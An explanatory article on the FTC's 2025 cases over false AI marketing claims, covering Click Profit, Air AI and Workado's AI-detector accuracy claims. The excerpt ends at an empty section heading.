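# The Federal Trade Commission's AI deception cases under Andrew Ferguson in 2025

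## The law on false AI claims and the cases Ferguson inherited

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that protects consumers from dishonest business and enforces part of antitrust law. Its cases about artificial intelligence rest mostly on a much older law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who had been a commissioner since 2024, became chairman in January 2025. Over the following year the agency kept bringing cases against companies for what they told buyers about AI. These companies included Click Profit, which promised passive income from online stores, Air AI, which sold software meant to replace human sales staff, and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Lawyers call false or inflated claims about AI "AI washing". *FTC Files New “AI Washing”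 Case*, a note on the Air AI complaint by the law firm Perkins Coie, traces the term to "greenwashing".

In the same year, the agency dropped a broader theory that the maker of an AI tool could be liable for what its users might do with it. Whether enforcement narrowed to fraud and false claims depends on what the law already covered and what Ferguson inherited from the previous chair, Lina Khan. Nearly all the cases settled, so most of the facts in them remain the FTC's allegations.

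### Deception, substantiation and unfairness

The working definition of deception comes from an October 1983 letter in which the FTC (1983) explained its enforcement policy to the chairman of a House committee. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency need not show that anyone was misled. It considers the advertisement as a whole, so an accurate sentence in the small print may not correct a false headline. If a seller targets a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

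The FTC rarely has trouble showing that a claim is material. It presumes that express claims are, and it usually presumes the same of claims about a product's purpose, efficacy or cost. A company that advertises what its AI can do will therefore struggle to argue that the claim did not matter to buyers.

The agency generally leaves alone puffery, meaning obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but context can turn a boast into a claim. In an example from the 1983 letter, a seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", and the Commission rejected the puffery defense because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other, grossly exaggerated claims. AI marketing raises the same difficulty because slogans about revolutionary technology tend to appear beside specific promises about performance or income.

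A claim can also break the law before anyone has shown it to be false. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC reaffirmed that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they publish them. The reasoning is that an objective claim carries a second, silent one: that the seller has grounds for it. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Where the advertisement promises no particular level of proof, the amount required depends on

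- the type of claim and the type of product;
- the consequences if the claim is false, and the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of developing the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

Evidence gathered after a company makes a claim may persuade the FTC not to sue or to accept a narrower order, and the agency conceded that suing over a claim since proved true is often inappropriate. But later proof does not cure the original violation. This rule helps the government in AI cases because a request for a company's files may be enough to show that it never tested its model, while establishing how well the model performs can take expert testing.

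Unfairness is a separate ground that doesn't require a misleading statement. The FTC set out the test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later put a version of it into the statute. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The letter rules out "trivial or merely speculative harms", though a footnote counts a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, as substantial. This leaves much room for disagreement about a new technology whose harms are mostly predicted.

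Perkins Coie pointed out that the FTC also applies consumer protections to sales between businesses, particularly when the buyers are small firms. Many buyers of AI products are small firms.

### Two routes, and why only some cases bring refunds

The FTC can pursue a company inside the agency or in federal court, according to the overview of its powers that it revised in July 2025 (FTC, 2025). In an administrative case, the commissioners vote to issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. If the company fights the charges, the case goes before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, and then a court of appeals. If it settles, it signs a consent agreement, usually without admitting liability. The agency takes public comments for 30 days and then decides whether to make the order final. A final consent order governs the company's future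 conduct, and each violation could cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's announcement of the Workado settlement.

Going to court is faster when a scheme is still taking in money. Section 13(b) of the Act lets the FTC ask a federal judge directly for an injunction. For decades the agency also used the section to obtain refunds, until the Supreme Court ended the practice on April 22, 2021. The FTC had accused Scott Tucker's payday-lending companies of deceiving borrowers, and a trial court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed, according to the syllabus in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). They reasoned that Section 13(b) provides for a "permanent injunction", which governs future conduct, while restitution repairs past harm. They also reasoned that Congress would hardly have enacted Section 19, which allows monetary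 relief under set conditions, only two years after Section 13(b) if the earlier section already allowed the same relief without conditions.

For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC is left with a slow, two-stage path, described in the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The agency must first win a final administrative order. Then it must bring a second case in federal court under Section 19, within three years of the violation, and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

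When a company or person breaks a specific FTC rule, the agency can sue for consumer redress under Section 19 without first completing an administrative case. The FTC notes that violators owe compensation for the injury regardless of what they knew. They also face civil penalties if they knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited their conduct. Two rules matter most for AI schemes. The Business Opportunity Rule covers offers to set a buyer up in business for a fee, and requires sellers to provide disclosure documents and proof of any earnings claims. The Telemarketing Sales Rule bans deceptive and abusive selling by telephone.

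The money at stake therefore depends more on whether a rule covered the sale than on how false the claim was. A seller of "AI-powered" online stores who invents earnings figures probably falls under the Business Opportunity Rule. A software company that invents an accuracy figure probably violates only Section 5, and a court hearing a Section 13(b) case cannot order the company to refund anyone. Some product-claim cases still produce money because the company agrees to pay in a settlement.

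Even a large judgment may yield little, because the amount in such cases reflects the alleged loss, while the FTC collects what the defendants have left. In a business-opportunity case that the agency filed in February 2025, one defendant accepted a judgment of $48,597,538, and the order suspended part of it once that defendant paid $35,000, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps* (2026).

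### What Ferguson took over

Khan's FTC announced five cases together under the name Operation AI Comply. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) dates the announcement to September 25, 2024. One of the cases, FBA Machine, had begun that June. The five cases rest on quite different legal grounds, though the FTC presented them as a single campaign.

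| Company | What it sold | Main theory | Route | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | Deceptive claims about the product | Consent order | 5-0 |
| Ascend Ecom | Online stores | Deceptive earnings claims | Federal court | 5-0 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training and online stores | Deceptive earnings claims | Federal court | 5-0 |
| FBA Machine | Online stores | Deceptive earnings claims | Federal court | 5-0 |
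| Rytr | A writing tool with a review generator | Supplying the means of deception; unfairness | Consent order | 3-2 |

In the three store cases, courts temporarily halted the businesses and put them under receivers, outsiders whom a judge appoints to take control of a company. AI was nearly incidental to these cases, because the alleged lie was about how much money buyers would make. The FTC also relied on its rules, charging Ecommerce Empire Builders under the Business Opportunity Rule, as DataGuidance noted.

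Unlike in the other cases, the FTC alleged that Rytr gave its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive other people, not that it lied to the customers themselves. LexBlog's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI Enabled Products* (2024) quotes the phrase from the charges. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, voted no.

The votes are the best early evidence of what Ferguson would later keep. He supported four of the five cases, and all four were about what a seller had told a buyer. By this count, the theory he opposed accounted for a small part of Khan's AI program. The count somewhat understates that program, because the FTC's announcement also listed earlier AI cases, including one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for allegedly using facial recognition in its stores without reasonable safeguards. That case concerned the company's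 conduct and had little to do with advertising.

### DoNotPay and accessiBe

The FTC began two cases about product claims under Khan and announced their conclusion under Ferguson. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had retained no attorneys to check the quality of the legal features, a point the agency repeated when it announced the final order. The complaint also covered a tool that supposedly scanned a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The case is a nearly pure application of the substantiation rule, since much of it rests on the company's alleged failure to test its claims.

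DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that it could substitute for any professional service. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC dates the final order to January 2025, when the chairmanship changed hands, and MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025) dates the announcement to February 11. Because this was so close to the handover, the case shows little about the new leadership.

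The accessiBe case is better evidence, because the new Commission had to decide whether to finish it. The company sold accessWidget, an AI-powered plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, technical standards for making sites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC alleged in a proposed complaint in January 2025 that the plug-in did not make all customers' sites compliant. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented third-party articles and reviews as independent opinion and had failed to disclose its connections to the supposed reviewers. The company agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making misleading claims.

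The FTC (2025) wrote to commenters on April 21, 2025, after the comment period, and announced the final order the next day. The vote was 3-0, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With accessiBe For Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance* (2025). Both companies agreed to pay in administrative settlements. Without their agreement, the agency acting on its own authority could only have ordered them to stop.

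### The commissioners and their priorities

By law the Commission has five seats, and no more than three may go to one party. The 5-0 votes of September 2024 were therefore bipartisan, unlike the 3-0 votes of 2025. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on March 18, 2025. Techdirt's *Trump Illegally Purges FTC’s Democratic Commissioners, Gutting What’s Left Of Agency Independence* (2025) condemned the firings as a plain violation of federal law. The Supreme Court later held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may fire such commissioners, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to a June 30, 2026 post in Techdirt's *Alvaro Bedoya* archive.

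Mark Meador, a third Republican, joined Ferguson and Holyoak in April 2025, and the three cast the 3-0 votes. After Holyoak left in November 2025, the votes were 2-0. Meador was still speaking for the agency in September 2026, when *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* (Keith, 2026) reported that he had attacked Khan for putting personal and political priorities first. In November 2026, Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, to be a commissioner (Appel, 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*). Because the unanimous votes in this period reflect agreement only among Republicans, they cannot show what a full Commission would have done.

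Ferguson's 2024 votes are one guide to the chairman's priorities, but Mufarrige, whose bureau brings the cases, has described the agency's aims more directly. "On day one, the Trump-Vance FTC reprioritized combatting fraud that harms American markets," Mufarrige said in a January 2026 statement reprinted by the National Law Review. When announcing the Workado settlement, Mufarrige said, "Misleading claims about AI undermine competition." On this view, dishonest sellers take customers from honest ones, which is a reason for policing AI claims that a pro-business administration could readily accept.

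In September, Mufarrige (2025) called privacy and AI "two topics of enormous significance" in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, summarized the director's remarks on the same subjects in *FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director on Privacy Rules and AI Regulation*. According to the summary, the director said the administration wanted economic growth through AI and did not want to strangle it with regulation, but the agency would still go after people who used AI to promote fraud or made false claims about AI products. Perkins Coie expected AI-washing cases to continue because they advance no novel theory of liability.

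It is less clear how high AI ranked among the bureau's concerns. When Mufarrige set out enforcement priorities in March 2026, National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026) highlighted ticket sales, payment fraud and deceptive subscriptions. At an FTC workshop on consumer finance, Mufarrige named impersonation as the most pressing emerging problem and called competition the first line of defense for consumers, which Kelley Drye's *FTC’s “Future of Consumer Financial Protection” Workshop* described as in line with Ferguson's stated priorities. Comments on AI at the workshop were brief, and the law firm put them under the heading of AI as a vehicle for fraud.

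## Click Profit, Air AI and other AI-themed money-making schemes

On March 3, 2025, about six weeks after Ferguson took over, the FTC sued the operators of Click Profit, a Miami business that sold managed online stores. It filed the case under seal in federal court in Florida and asked the judge to freeze their assets, leaving the defendants less chance to move money before the court acted. The agency relied on Amazon's figures for the stores as of mid-2024, so its staff may well have started the investigation under Khan.

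### Click Profit and the "super computer"

According to the FTC's *Plaintiff's Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Click Profit offered to open a store for the buyer on Amazon, Walmart or TikTok, choose and ship the products, and deal with customers, while the buyer took most of the profit. Prices varied over time. In one version, a "bronze" package cost $45,000 and gave the buyer 65% of net profits, "silver" cost $60,000 for 70%, and "gold" cost $75,000 for 75%. Buyers paid extra for inventory.

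Click Profit cited partnerships with brands such as Nike and Disney, and its use of AI, as reasons such a store would outsell the millions of others on Amazon. Patrick McGeoghean, a co-founder, told buyers that private software used AI and machine learning to find the most profitable products. Supposedly, sixteen developers had spent more than three years and nearly $5 million building this "super computer", and it had already generated around $100 million in sales. The AI claim made the earnings claim easier to believe because it offered an explanation for how people with no retail experience could make money without doing any work.

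The FTC alleged that the stores mostly sold a seemingly random assortment of off-brand goods, including makeup applicators, drying racks and paper clips. Its case about the AI looks weaker than the rest. The agency called the AI claim false more than once, but when explaining why, it said only that the defendants did not "appear to employ" proprietary, advanced AI to select products.

The FTC had much better evidence on earnings, because Amazon keeps records of what its merchants sell. One of Click Profit's websites advertised average revenue of $446,509 a year. According to Amazon data the FTC cited, none of the company's 230 Amazon stores had come close to that in its lifetime. About 14% had never sold anything, and the median store had total sales of about $14,000. After Amazon's fees, the share of stores that had earned nothing rose to about 21%, and the median fell to about $7,200.

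A Click Profit sales representative quoted one prospective buyer $45,000 for the bronze package and another $10,000 for inventory. If that buyer's store had performed like the median one, it would have taken in about $7,200 after Amazon's fees, leaving the buyer with a loss of $47,800, or 87% of the $55,000 spent. Selling leftover stock might have recovered a little. But Click Profit also charged at least $3 per shipment, took a share of any profits and asked for more inventory money several times a year, so many buyers probably did worse.

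Amazon had blocked, suspended or shut down around 95% of the stores at some point, and about 78% were not operating by mid-2024. The average store made sales for 6.7 months. The defendants never contested these figures at trial, but they come from a third party's records and are more reliable than customer complaints.

The standard contract barred customers from publishing disparaging comments, even true ones, and the FTC alleged that the company enforced this with threats. One customer who had invested his life savings posted honest negative reviews. A lawyer hired by Craig Emslie, the chief executive, threatened to take the home and pensions of the customer and his wife, and the reviews came down.

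### Air AI's phone agent

Air AI Technologies, of Phoenix, Arizona, did have an AI product, and the dispute was partly over how badly it worked. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed on August 25, the FTC accused the company, five related firms and three principals of taking roughly $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses since February 2023.

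The main product, the Access Card, cost between $15,000 and $30,000. It combined business coaching with an automatic dialer, a checkout and loan platform, an analytics tool that never materialized, and a "conversational AI" that was supposed to replace human sales staff. The company advertised phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes that sounded like a real person, with "infinite memory" and "perfect recall". It also claimed the software could do a full-time agent's whole job without training or management.

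The FTC alleged that some cardholders never got the phone agent. Others found that it often couldn't place outbound calls, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately, and that they had to script an answer to everything a caller might ask. One customer spent months on a test agent to show to a building company, but gave up on presenting it after the software read out parts of the script not meant for callers, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions the script didn't cover.

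These are individual customers' experiences. The agency cited no systematic test of the software and no failure rate, so its complaint is better evidence that the product failed some buyers badly than of how well it worked in general.

The more expensive offer was a license, usually priced at $25,000 to $100,000, to resell the phone agent to other businesses. License holders would receive a percentage of what Air AI earned from their clients' calls. In its marketing videos, the company claimed that a very small client using ten AI agents would bring the license holder about $10,000 a year, and that a client with 12,000 would bring $1 million a month. Both figures come to roughly $1,000 a year per agent. At that rate, the buyer of a $100,000 license needed clients running about 100 agents for a full year to break even. According to the FTC, many buyers could not resell the product to anyone.

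Air AI reassured buyers with refund guarantees. Under one Access Card contract, customers could cancel for a full refund if they had not used the product to generate revenue of at least twice its cost within six months. Some license contracts promised a full buy-back for any reason after 120 days, if the customer met conditions such as placing a certain number of calls. The FTC alleged that the company rarely paid these refunds. In August 2024 Ryan O'Donnell, one of its principals, told several customers by email that the owners were "completely out of cash", but the company kept selling licenses. One customer worried that any refund would come from new buyers' money.

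Many customers had borrowed to pay, some through loans that Air AI arranged at interest rates of up to 24.99%. The FTC put individual losses at up to $100,000 in its complaint, but gave a figure of $250,000 when it announced the case. Mufarrige argued in the announcement that false promises like these "undermine legitimate business's adoption of AI". He was repeating the argument about honest competition and adding that fraud slows the spread of a technology the administration wants businesses to use.

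### How much of the charges concerned AI

The FTC's announcements of both cases featured AI prominently, but the counts in the complaints, or separate legal charges, were mostly about other things.

| Subject of the charge | Click Profit (nine counts) | Air AI (four counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | I, IV, VI, VII | I, parts of III and IV |
| Missing disclosure document | V | Part of IV |
| Refunds | None | II, parts of III and IV |
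| AI or product performance | Half of II | Part of III |
| Brand affiliation | Half of II, and IX | None |
| Reviews and intimidation | III, VIII | None |

AI accounted for only half of one count in the FTC's Click Profit complaint, Count II, which also covered the company's supposed partnerships with Nike and Disney. The FTC charged the partnership claim again in Count IX as a violation of its rule against impersonating businesses, and breaking a rule opens a route to refunds. The AI claim rested on Section 5 alone, so it did little to help the FTC recover money.

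None of the four counts against Air AI was about AI alone. The FTC brought Count III under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, because the company sold by phone, and alleged that it had misrepresented its services' performance, its refund policy and customers' likely earnings. But Count III covered only the Access Card. For the licenses, which cost the most and had the phone agent as their core feature, the agency alleged false earnings claims, false refund promises and missing disclosures. It described the software's faults at length but did not charge them as a separate violation of Section 5, perhaps because a refund that never arrived is much easier to document than the general quality of software.

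The Business Opportunity Rule applies differently to the two products because it covers only sellers who solicit someone to enter a new business, require a payment, and promise to provide locations, customers or other outlets, or to buy back what the purchaser makes. In the FTC's view, Air AI's licenses met this test because the company promised buyers a business reselling its software and a thousand leads.

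Sellers under the rule must give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay. The document must cover the seller's identity, litigation history, refund policy and earnings claims, and list contact details for earlier purchasers. Nearly every Click Profit store was blocked at some point, so a few phone calls to earlier purchasers might have been enough to put prospective buyers off.

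In Count III of the Click Profit complaint, the FTC charged the threats against reviewers as an unfair practice. This has some bearing on whether enforcement narrowed, because it shows that the agency under Ferguson had not given up on unfairness. Here it applied the theory to a company's treatment of its own customers, where the alleged injury had already happened.

### What the orders gave buyers

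Click Profit's operators settled in August 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge had already halted the business and put it under a receiver. The settlement permanently banned the defendants from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about earnings, brand affiliations or their use of AI, according to the FTC. It also included a $13.6 million judgment against three of the four founders and managers and their companies, and a $7.3 million judgment against the fourth, Jason Masri, and two more companies.

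The defendants share liability under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) against Masri, so the smaller sum is part of the same consumer losses as the larger one, and the two should not be added together to make $20.9 million. The larger sum, $13,625,783, comes to about $59,000 for each of the 230 Amazon stores. This average is rough because some buyers never got a store, but it is consistent with the agency's allegation that customers typically paid more than $50,000.

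The defendants will not pay anything like the full amount unless they hid assets. A suspended judgment works in stages:

1. The defendants give the FTC sworn statements of what they own.
2. The court enters judgment for the full sum, and the defendants surrender the cash and property listed in the order.
3. The court suspends the rest of the debt.
4. If the FTC later shows that a defendant concealed or misvalued a significant asset, the court lifts the suspension, and that defendant immediately owes the remainder with interest.

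Masri had to give up $35,000 in cash, the contents of several bank accounts, five Florida properties, a 2021 Ferrari and a 2021 Audi sports car. William Holton, another co-founder, nominally owed the full $13.6 million. Under the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) against Holton and one company, he paid $15,000 and gave up a 2020 Ford pickup that still had a loan on it. The orders list no value for the property, and the receiver passes on only the net proceeds from its sale. The FTC can use the money for refunds or, if direct refunds are impractical, for related relief. Anything left over goes to the Treasury.

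Air AI's buyers fared much worse. The parties told the court in February 2026 that the defendants had signed a settlement, according to the FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment* (2026). The agency filed that motion on March 24, after the commissioners had approved the deal 2-0. The FTC said the judgment was for $18 million, of which the operators would pay $50,000. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, noted that they had 60 days to pay and that the reduction depended on the truth of their financial disclosures.

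The $50,000 is about a quarter of one percent of the alleged $19 million in losses. If the FTC divided it in proportion to each customer's loss, someone who lost $100,000 would get roughly $263.

The difference between the two cases probably has more to do with what assets were left than with how serious the agency thought the conduct was. The Florida court froze the assets of people who still owned houses and cars. O'Donnell had told Air AI's customers that the money was gone a year before the FTC sued, and by then at least four private plaintiffs had also sued. An earlier case might have saved more, although a company that spends its money quickly often leaves little to recover.

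Past buyers will get back only part of their money at best under these orders. Future buyers benefit more, because the bans apply to the individuals as well as to their companies, which they could abandon and replace. The Click Profit orders also give the FTC a strong position if a defendant tries to escape the debt through bankruptcy, because the agency can treat the facts in its complaint as true without proving them again. Air AI's operators may no longer sell business opportunities, but they can still sell AI software if they do not misrepresent it.

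### The other cases

The Click Profit complaint is almost the same as one the FTC filed in August 2023, under Khan, apart from the "super computer". The earlier complaint was against Automators AI, whose operators sold managed Amazon and Walmart stores and offered to teach customers to use AI to run their own. The FTC alleged that most clients lost significant amounts of money and that the two platforms routinely suspended the stores.

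Much of the 2025 activity was finishing cases Khan had begun. All three of the store schemes from Operation AI Comply settled that year, on similar terms. Ascend Ecom's owners accepted a $25 million judgment, partly suspended, and the FTC banned them from selling business coaching. Ecommerce Empire Builders had sold ready-made storefronts for as much as $35,000 and promised profits of $10,000 a month. Its owner gave up rental properties and luxury watches toward a $9,786,124 judgment, according to the FTC. The operator of FBA Machine agreed to a ban in July 2025, the FTC announced. The judgment was more than $15.7 million, also partly suspended, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

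In a newer case, the FTC alleged that Growth Cave, a California business that sold online programs and credit repair, took about $50 million from consumers, more than Click Profit and Air AI combined. AI was again a small part of the case. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, noted that the agency accused the company of misrepresenting its "AI software", among other allegations. The case settled in January 2026. The executives had to sell assets including a multimillion-dollar house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari, the San Fernando Valley Sun reported.

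The Growth Cave case is hard to credit to one chair. The FTC filed it on February 10, 2025, after a 4-0 vote in which Khan did not take part, according to a copy of the agency's announcement in *FTC Takes Action to Stop Sprawling ‘Growth Cave’ Business Opportunity*. The announcement calls Khan a commissioner rather than chair, which suggests that the vote came after the handover, but the staff had probably done most of the work before then. Both Democrats still on the Commission must have voted yes, which suggests that suing over invented earnings was not a partisan question.

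Commentators have sometimes applied the AI label too broadly. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz included Ecom Genie in its list of similar cases and wrote that the company had promised income "through AI tools". The FTC (2025) settlement announcement described false promises of big returns from selling on Amazon and Walmart, but did not present AI as part of the deception. The four cases below each include an alleged AI claim.

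| Scheme | AI claim, as alleged | Money involved, as alleged | Outcome | Case begun under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | "Cutting edge" AI tools would produce passive income | At least $25 million lost | Ban; $25 million judgment, partly suspended | Khan |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Buyers would build an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" | Up to $35,000 per storefront | Ban; $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended | Khan |
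| FBA Machine | AI-powered software would run stores with guaranteed income | More than $15.9 million lost | Ban; judgment of over $15.7 million, partly suspended | Khan |
| Growth Cave | False claims about its "AI software" | About $50 million taken | $48.6 million judgment, partly suspended; assets sold for redress | Filed under Ferguson, probably prepared under Khan |

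## Workado and the claim of 98 percent accuracy

The case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, was entirely about how well its AI software worked, whereas the money-making cases mostly involved AI as a way to sell something else. The FTC announced a proposed settlement on April 28, 2025. Like DoNotPay and accessiBe before it, Workado settled through the agency's administrative process. The investigation probably began under Khan, because the evidence includes copies of the company's website from October 2023 and April 2024, and Workado dropped the disputed advertising in June 2024.

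Workado sells tools for producing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector colored each sentence of a submitted text red, orange or green, depending on how likely AI was to have written it. A limited version was free. From September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month, with suggested rewrites of anything the detector flagged, according to the FTC's *Complaint*.

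Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, with 98.3% accuracy. It also claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. On its website, the company warned that search engines and professors might mark down writing that looked like AI's. It presented errors as a strength, saying the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

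### The students' model

Workado had not built its detection model. Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Sivesind and Winje, trained it for a bachelor's thesis and published it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the public description that accompanies the model, reports that they trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. When they tested it on other abstracts, it classified 98.2% correctly.

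Workado's figure was therefore close to a real result, but that result was for a different kind of text. The students had not trained this model on blog posts, Wikipedia, or anything written by GPT-4, Claude or Bard. They had also published related models trained partly or wholly on Wikipedia introductions, one of which would have fitted Workado's description of its training data somewhat better.

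The FTC alleged that Workado never tested the detector on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. The company relied only on the students' results for academic text, although they had also published much lower figures for non-academic text. The agency brought a single count under Section 5, charging that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no adequate evidence for it. The second alternative did not require the FTC to show how accurate the detector was on marketing copy, and the agency cited no test that measured this.

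### What the 53 percent measured

The FTC was less careful with the numbers in its publicity than in its complaint. Its April announcement said independent testing had found the detector just 53% accurate on general-purpose content. But the complaint gave the best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic text as 74.5%, and its 53.2% figure was the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified. The "independent testing" appears to have been the students' own, and was independent only in the sense that Workado took no part in it.

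The difference depends on three terms:

- Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the detector labels correctly.
- Recall is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as AI.
- A false positive is a human-written text that it labels as AI.

Suppose someone tests the detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. A recall of 53.2% means it catches 532 of the AI texts, and an accuracy of 74.5% means it classifies 1,490 of the 2,000 texts correctly. It must therefore classify 958 of the human texts correctly, which leaves 42 false positives.

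| | Labeled AI | Labeled human |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written texts | 532 | 468 |
| 1,000 human-written texts | 42 | 958 |

This calculation assumes that both percentages come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The FTC did not say so, and it called the 74.5% the developers' "best result," which suggests there was more than one test.

The students' other results support the assumption of equal numbers of AI and human texts. On abstracts, Sivesind and Winje report an accuracy of 98.2%, a recall of 99.7% and a precision (the share of texts labeled AI that really were AI) of 96.8%. In a test with 1,000 texts of each kind, that recall and precision would mean 997 AI texts caught and 33 human texts wrongly labeled AI. The model would then be right on 1,964 of 2,000 texts, which is exactly 98.2%. The results for Wikipedia text, probably the non-academic text in question,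 also fit an equal split. But the students' description does not include the academic model's scores on Wikipedia text, so it can't be used to confirm that the 74.5% and the 53.2% belong together.

If AI had written only a third of the texts, the same two percentages would mean the model wrongly flagged about 15% of the human texts, rather than 4%.

Mufarrige said in the announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This is nearly right for catching AI text, since a coin would catch 500 of the 1,000 AI texts in the example and the model caught 532. But a coin would also wrongly flag 500 of the 1,000 human texts, while the model flagged 42. Overall, the coin would get 1,000 answers right and the model got 1,490.

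In its complaint, the FTC applied the coin comparison more narrowly, to a customer checking whether AI-written marketing copy would be detected as AI. Recall is the right measure for that customer, who would have been falsely reassured about nearly half of such texts. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) was also more precise, tying the 53% to AI-generated text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a research and advocacy group, still repeated the looser version in a June news post, calling the service "only 53% accurate". The legal case does not depend on which figure people use, because 74.5% is also far below 98%.

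The confusion matters more for students. The FTC warned in the complaint that a detector's result could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating, but it gave no rate for such false positives. If the worked example is right, the rate was about 4%, much lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss but still high enough to do harm where most students are honest. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector would catch about 53 of those and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 900, so roughly four in ten accusations would be false.

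Even this is only a rough guide, because school essays differ from both abstracts and encyclopedia entries, and the AI text in the students' datasets came from GPT-3 and ChatGPT rather than the newer systems Workado named.

### Evidence for future claims

The FTC issued the final order on August 21, 2025, without changing the text it had proposed in April. It announced the approval on August 28, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025).

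Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make a claim about how well its products detect AI-generated text or images only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it whenever it makes or repeats the claim. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be good, extensive and recent enough when considered alongside everything else known on the subject.

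This wording would suit an advertisement for almost any product. The section on records is much more specific to machine learning. For any claim about a detector, Workado must keep documents on

- how it designed the test and why it chose those methods and metrics;
- the test data, where they came from, and the proportion in each category;
- how it processed the test data, and whether it processed the training data differently;
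- what it did to keep the same material out of both the training and test sets;
- why the test data suit the way customers are expected to use the product;
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong answers like the one above.

The requirement on overlap addresses a common way to inflate a score, since a model may do well on texts it has already seen but poorly on new ones. The FTC said the Norwegian students had avoided this. Workado allegedly failed the requirement on expected use, because it took a result for research abstracts and advertised it to people who wrote marketing copy. A confusion matrix would have revealed the other problem in the case, because it shows recall and false positives separately, which a single accuracy figure does not.

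Another company could use these requirements to check its own AI advertising before the FTC asks for its files. But the order binds only Workado, sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no particular test. It also depends on what experts generally accept, which is still unsettled for many AI products. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said that standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing, but would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

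It is especially hard to decide how recent the evidence for an AI detector must be, because the systems it tries to detect keep changing. The order sets no testing schedule and does not require Workado to improve its product, and Workado can comply by making no claims about effectiveness. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* overstates the order when it interprets it as requiring Workado to repeat its tests and update its software every time it claims to spot AI content. Still, an old test on ChatGPT abstracts will not be enough if Workado wants to advertise that it can detect the latest chatbots.

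Better evidence might involve a comparison like the one in a University of Waterloo thesis. David (2026) collected human writing and matching samples from several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, then used them to compare detectors, including classifiers based on RoBERTa, the base model the Norwegian students had used. A company selling to marketers would still have to add marketing copy to the test samples.

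### What customers got

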